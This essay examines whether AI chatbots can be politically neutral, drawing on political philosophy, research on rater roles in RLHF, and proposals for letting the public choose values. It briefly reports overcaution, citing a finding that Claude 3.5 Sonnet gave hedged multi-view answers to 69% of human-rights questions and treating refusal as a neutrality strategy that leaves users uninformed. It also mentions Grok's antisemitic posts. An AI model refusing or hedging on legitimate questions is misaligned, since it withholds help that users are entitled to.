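Philosophers have argued about this for decades, though usually in relation to governments. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality: of aim, of effect and of procedure. Neutrality of procedure means justifying a decision without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to neutral ones such as impartiality.

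According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), Rawls thought nobody could achieve all three together. He considered neutrality of effect impossible because a society's institutions, such as its schools, inevitably make some outlooks more popular than others. He claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory. Other defenders of neutrality usually don't require neutrality of effect either, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. By this standard, a fair summary of the abortion debate could be neutral even if it persuaded more people to one side than the other.

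Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, was more skeptical. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) retells two of his examples. In one, two children each ask their father to take their side in a dispute. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. He may be neutral, but the weaker child won't think he is fair. In the other, Somalia and Ethiopia are at war, and Uruguay, which has no ties with either, could supply a product that only one of them lacks. Sending it would look like taking sides, but sending nothing is also taking sides if withholding help counts as a hindrance.

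Raz concluded that whether an action is neutral depends on the baseline we compare it with, and that we have no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. A chatbot's developer has the same problem when deciding how much space to give each side. If 80% of the public holds one view and 20% holds the opposite, the developer could be neutral between the views by giving them equal space, or neutral between the people who hold them by giving each view space in proportion to its support.

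Raz also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take this as a reason to look for approximations, whereas Iwasa reads Raz as denying that we can even approximate neutrality. Both readings are partly right, because people who agree on a baseline can measure which chatbot comes closer to it, but this won't settle a disagreement about the baseline.

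### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons why no AI system can fully achieve it:

- Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which some outlooks reject.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a political position.
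- Doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict a model's effects, so nobody can confirm that a model is neutral.
- Training text and raters bring in biases, and even a model that is balanced on average can give a one-sided answer on occasion.

Iwasa uses arithmetic to show why a middle position isn't neutral. Suppose one citizen wants a government to provide −4 units of some good and another wants 6. Providing 1 unit is equally far from what each wants. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1 unit, providing it favors that person, and no amount is equally far from all three. The government could make the distances nearly equal by providing 1,000 units, but nobody wants that. A chatbot that gives centrist answers is like the government providing 1 unit, because it pleases centrists, while one that refuses everybody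 is like the government providing 1,000, because it treats people nearly equally but gives nobody what they want.

Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth pursuing, because it respects people's freedom to decide for themselves and because reasonable people can disagree about which view is best. They propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four in the table concern a single answer, the next three one system's overall behavior, and the last the whole market. The examples are invented.

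| Approximation | What happens when a user asks whether abortion should be legal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to discuss it | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It states the current law and stops there | The user may take this as support for the law |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out the main positions | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
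| Output transparency | It gives an opinion and labels it as one-sided | The opinion may still sway the user |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same answer | It ignores what each user wants |
| Reflective neutrality | It gives liberals a liberal answer and conservatives a conservative one | It reinforces what people already think |
| System transparency | The company publishes the chatbot's general lean | The lean remains |
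| Neutrality through diversity | The user picks from chatbots with different outlooks | Conflicting answers may confuse people |

Fisher and colleagues rated each approximation of neutrality on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None did well on all five, but uniform neutrality came closest, failing only on user control. Some approximations are also incompatible, since a chatbot can't give everyone the same answer and also mirror each user's politics.

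Fisher and colleagues' formal definition of diversity requires the variance of different models' answers to exceed some threshold, but variance doesn't depend on where the answers are centered. Suppose three chatbots stand at −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Their variance is about 0.11. Three chatbots at −0.3, 0 and 0.3 have a variance of only 0.06, so the market in which every chatbot leans left counts as more diverse. Fisher and colleagues say today's market isn't neutral yet because its models mostly share a liberal bias, so they wouldn't call this one neutral either. But ruling out such a market requires deciding where the center is.

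Fisher and colleagues also had to make value judgements to test their ideas, and they openly call these choices subjective. They decided how a model should handle each kind of political question, then tested several models. A question based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights should get a direct answer, while a statement from the Political Compass should get several viewpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 69% of the human rights questions, which they counted as too cautious. Many people would agree that those questions deserve direct answers, but the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which some free-market conservatives would dispute.

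### Whether a modest promise survives

A company could accept all of these arguments and still promise that its chatbot will treat both sides of a dispute alike. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) offers a way to define such a promise. Most philosophers have defined a government's neutrality by the intentions behind its policies or by their effects, but Patten defines it by the policies themselves. By his definition, which he calls neutrality of treatment, a government is neutral if its policies accommodate rival ways of life equally.

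In one of his examples, a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a few want to play cricket, so the softball players benefit much more, and the cricketers may never have enough players for a game. The town has still treated them alike, because the same rule applies to both. By contrast, a government that taxes one group's goods at 15% and a rival group's at 25% treats them unequally, whatever its reasons and even if the tax changes nobody's habits.

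ChatGPT treated people unequally in this sense when it wrote a poem praising Biden but refused to write one praising Trump. Critics could see the double standard without knowing what OpenAI intended or whether the difference changed any votes. Anthropic uses paired prompts to test for the same kind of inequality.

Neutrality of treatment avoids most of Fisher and colleagues' objections. Testers who can read a chatbot's answers don't need to know its developer's intentions. A chatbot can write an equally good essay for each side without finding a midpoint between them. If its answers vary at random, testers can repeat each prompt many times.

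Patten also accepts that neutrality depends on values that aren't neutral. He thinks governments should be neutral because people deserve a fair opportunity to live by their own values, which is a liberal ideal. He compares this to a country that stays out of a quarrel between two others to preserve its friendship with a third. The country is still neutral in how it treats the two, even though its motive is partial.

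Research on fair predictions also suggests that we shouldn't give up on a goal just because perfection is impossible. Suppose a program predicts who will commit another crime in two groups of 100 people, where 50 people in the first group and 40 in the second will reoffend. The program catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 20%, but only 8 of 60 in the second, or 13%. No program can equalize all three rates unless the groups reoffend equally often or its predictions are perfect. But Dai and Xiao describe a study of 18 real datasets by Bell and colleagues, who allowed small differences between groups and found many programs that came close to equality on all the conflicting measures.

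Political neutrality is harder to measure than false alarms. Even a modest promise of neutrality requires someone to decide which views deserve equal treatment. Patten excludes outlooks that would deny other people the freedom to live by their own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a narrower principle, under which a government is neutral only among ideals that reason can't rank as better or worse.

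The philosopher Michael Sandel raised a related problem in *Political Liberalism*, his review of Rawls's book (Sandel, 1994). He asked how people who set their moral views aside in politics could oppose slavery without relying on a moral view. Few people would want a chatbot to treat slavery as an open question. Someone who believes that abortion kills a person may object to a balanced answer on abortion in the same way, as may someone who believes that banning it violates a woman's basic rights. A developer who treats abortion as open and slavery as settled has made a moral judgement, even if most people would agree with it.

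Patten's argument also applies mainly to governments. He objects to using everyone's taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility that only some residents want, and says that private individuals don't have the same duty to be neutral. His argument therefore gives less support to demands for neutrality from chatbots that private companies sell. Even a government can have good reasons to depart from neutrality, and accuracy is surely one.

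Because strict neutrality is impossible, a company is wrong to claim that its model has no values. It can still promise to treat certain views alike, as long as it says which views and how it compares the answers.

### One question, four models

Each kind of model still requires someone to make choices about values. The table shows those choices for the question of whether abortion should be legal. It describes typical designs, not recorded answers from particular chatbots.

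| Model | Who decides | By what rule | What it leaves out | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference tuning | Staff who write the guidelines and raters who apply them | Favor the answers that raters prefer | Arguments that raters seldom reward | The answer, and sometimes the company's published principles |
| Declared conservative model | The owner and staff | Match the stated outlook | The best case for legal abortion, and disagreements among conservatives | The outlook, but the instructions only if the company publishes them |
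| Catholic model | The Church, and the company that chooses the documents | Match official teaching | Other faiths, and Catholics who disagree with the Church | The cited documents, but not why the system picked them |
| Neutral model | Company staff and sometimes a government buyer | Describe the main positions equally well and give no verdict | Views that staff consider too extreme | Both sides, but often not the rule for choosing them |

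An ordinary model might give much the same answer as a neutral one if its raters like balance. But the company that makes it hasn't promised balance, so a user who gets a one-sided answer can't easily say that the company broke its word.

Staff still have to decide how the declared conservative model answers questions about abortion. Some conservatives want a national ban, others would leave abortion to the states, and some libertarians oppose most restrictions. Staff can choose one of these positions or tell the model to describe the disagreement. A user who knows only that the chatbot is "conservative" can't predict which answer it will give.

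The Catholic model leaves its developer less freedom, because the Church consistently teaches in its official documents that abortion is gravely wrong and that the law should protect the unborn. Protestant churches disagree, so a chatbot with denominational settings could give two Christians different answers. In both cases the user can check the answer against a church's published teaching, which is a clearer standard than most political labels.

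The neutral model's staff still have to make many small choices, though they can make them fairly. On abortion, they have to choose between "fetus" and "unborn child", or tell the model to use both. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that loaded terms in a question can change a model's answer. Loaded terms in an answer may also influence its readers. Staff also have to decide how many positions to include, which one comes first, and whether to list a ban without exceptions.

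### What replacing the raters changes

The alternatives replace raters, or the instructions raters follow, so their effect depends on what the raters were supposed to be doing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- Extension. Raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. The designers can overrule them whenever they disagree.
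- Evidence. Raters provide information about the facts or about what a community believes. The designers should take this into account even if they expected something different.
- Authority. Raters decide on the public's behalf, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the company agrees to accept their decisions.

The instructions affect which role raters play. When raters are asked which answer about abortion best fits company policy, they do the work of company staff. When they are asked whether most people would find the answer fair, their responses are used as evidence of public opinion. Asking them whether the chatbot should be allowed to give that answer at all comes closer to giving them authority over what it says.

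Coyne treats InstructGPT's raters as an extension of OpenAI's researchers, who screened the raters for agreement and wrote their guidelines. If that is right, critics should direct most of their complaints at the company. Conservative raters who had to pass the same screening and follow the same guidelines would ideally give the same ratings as progressive ones, and any difference would mean that some raters were doing the job badly by the company's standard.

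xAI's guidelines for Grok's tutors keep raters in the extension role, but the judgement they extend is that of a different company. A Catholic chatbot relies more on evidence, because its documents show what a community teaches. Neutral models can use either role. Anthropic's written character traits extend the judgement of its staff, while a survey of whether Americans find an answer slanted would provide evidence of public opinion.

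None of these alternatives gives raters authority over how a chatbot handles political controversies. Coyne thinks raters should have that authority, because reasonable people disagree about these questions and the answers affect the whole public. He would let the company decide matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or formal. The federal neutrality rules have some democratic authority because they come from an elected president. But opponents of the president's party didn't get an equal say in defining "ideological dogmas".

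Coyne also warns companies against misrepresenting the role they give raters. A company might advertise that its raters represent the public but drop those who disagree with its staff. It would then appear to have handed over responsibility while keeping control, which Coyne suggests calling "responsibility laundering".

### Disclosure, consent, accountability and exit

Moving the choice of values elsewhere can still improve how someone makes it. With the alternatives, users might learn more about the choice, agree to it, or be able to leave, and someone might have to answer for mistakes.

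Disclosure helps because users can allow for a slant they know about. Magisterium AI does fairly well on disclosure, since readers can check the documents it cites. Grok did worse, because the instructions xAI published left out a line that contributed to Grok's antisemitic posts. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label", which could list a model's economic and social leanings separately and describe its training data and raters. They concede that someone would have to decide what goes on the label.

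A label would make a model's slant easier to reject, but it wouldn't fully protect users either. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. This is a problem for the exception in memo M-26-04 that permits ideological judgements if users can readily see them.

Consent is the best argument for religious models. Someone who opens a Catholic chatbot has agreed to hear Catholic teaching, while few users of an ordinary chatbot have agreed to its rating guidelines. But consent covers only what users reasonably expect. A Catholic who wants the Church's teaching hasn't agreed to hear a journal article's opinion presented as official doctrine, which a critic said happened on the question of women deacons. Consent is also weaker when someone else chooses the chatbot, as when a church picks one for its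 members or Grok replies to a widely read post.

Accountability depends on whether someone has the power to demand a correction. The Department of Energy can enforce its contract clause by withholding payment or ending the contract, but a Grok user has no such power. Coyne points out that treating raters as an extension of the staff keeps responsibility with the company. Giving raters real authority would spread responsibility more widely, which could make it harder to hold anyone accountable for a harmful answer.

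The main protection that openly political models offer is that a user who dislikes one can switch to another. But switching helps only if the other chatbots are different. A conservative who leaves one major chatbot will probably find that the next one also leans left, so a reliably conservative model would add a real choice. But as users sort themselves by party, their feedback could push the chatbots further apart.

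These protections work best in combination. China publishes its rules for chatbots, for example, but gives users no way to opt out of them. Citizens also can't opt out when they have to use an agency's chatbot, so accountability matters most for government models. A private model with declared values can rely more on consent and the ability to opt out, but only if its maker describes its outlook accurately.

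### Letting the public choose

A more ambitious reply to the skeptic is to let the public choose the values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that a developer who had found the correct moral theory still shouldn't simply build it into a powerful AI system, because reasonable people would disagree with the theory and the developer would be imposing it on them. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles that people with different values could accept. Google DeepMind (2020), where Gabriel worked, lists three ways to do this: an overlapping consensus, a veil of ignorance, and social choice.

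In an overlapping consensus, people support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which one person may support because they believe life is sacred and another because they believe rights reduce suffering. Protection from violence has very wide support, but this doesn't settle the debate over abortion, because people disagree about whether a fetus has the same right to protection as an adult. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they mean.

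People behind a veil of ignorance choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Google DeepMind (2023) tested this with a game in which some players harvested trees from a dense field and others from a sparse one. Players who didn't know their field in advance consistently preferred an AI assistant that helped the disadvantaged players. The method works less well for abortion, because somebody first has to decide whose position the chooser might end up in. People who might turn out to be the fetus could choose very different principles from people who might turn out to be the pregnant woman.

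Social choice means combining people's preferences, for example by voting. A representative panel could do this, and it would come closest to giving raters authority in Coyne's sense. But the organizers would have to decide how to count the votes and whether the panel represents Americans, all users, or everyone the chatbot affects. If the same 40% of a panel is outvoted on each of 20 questions, majority rule gives that group none of the decisions, while a proportional rule would give it 8. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose on one issue can win on others.

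The public could instead write the principles that guide a model's training. Coyne describes one such method, Collective Constitutional AI, in which the principles come from an outside body chosen, for example, because it is representative. The public would then have more control over the wording of the principles than over how the model interprets them. A principle such as "respect human dignity" could support either side on abortion, so the result would depend on how the model had learned to apply those words.

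Companies could also pool feedback from everyone who uses their chatbots. In a simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, pooling reduced how far the chatbots drifted apart. But someone still has to decide how much each rating counts. If every rating counts equally, the heaviest users have the most influence, and if each person counts equally, the largest group does.

Philosophers have doubts about all of these methods. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI don't provide enough justification or political legitimacy for answers on which people reasonably disagree. Bashir objects that Gabriel says little about who controls the process. A company that organizes a panel can choose the questions, and it can ignore the answers unless it has agreed to be bound by them.

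A panel might agree more easily on how a chatbot should discuss abortion than on whether abortion should be legal. People on both sides might agree that it should describe each position in terms its supporters accept and give no verdict. Gabriel's overlapping consensus requires only this kind of limited agreement. Each side also has a practical reason to accept such an agreement, since neither can be sure a company would choose its view. Some people would still consider a balanced answer immoral, and the panel would have decided against them.
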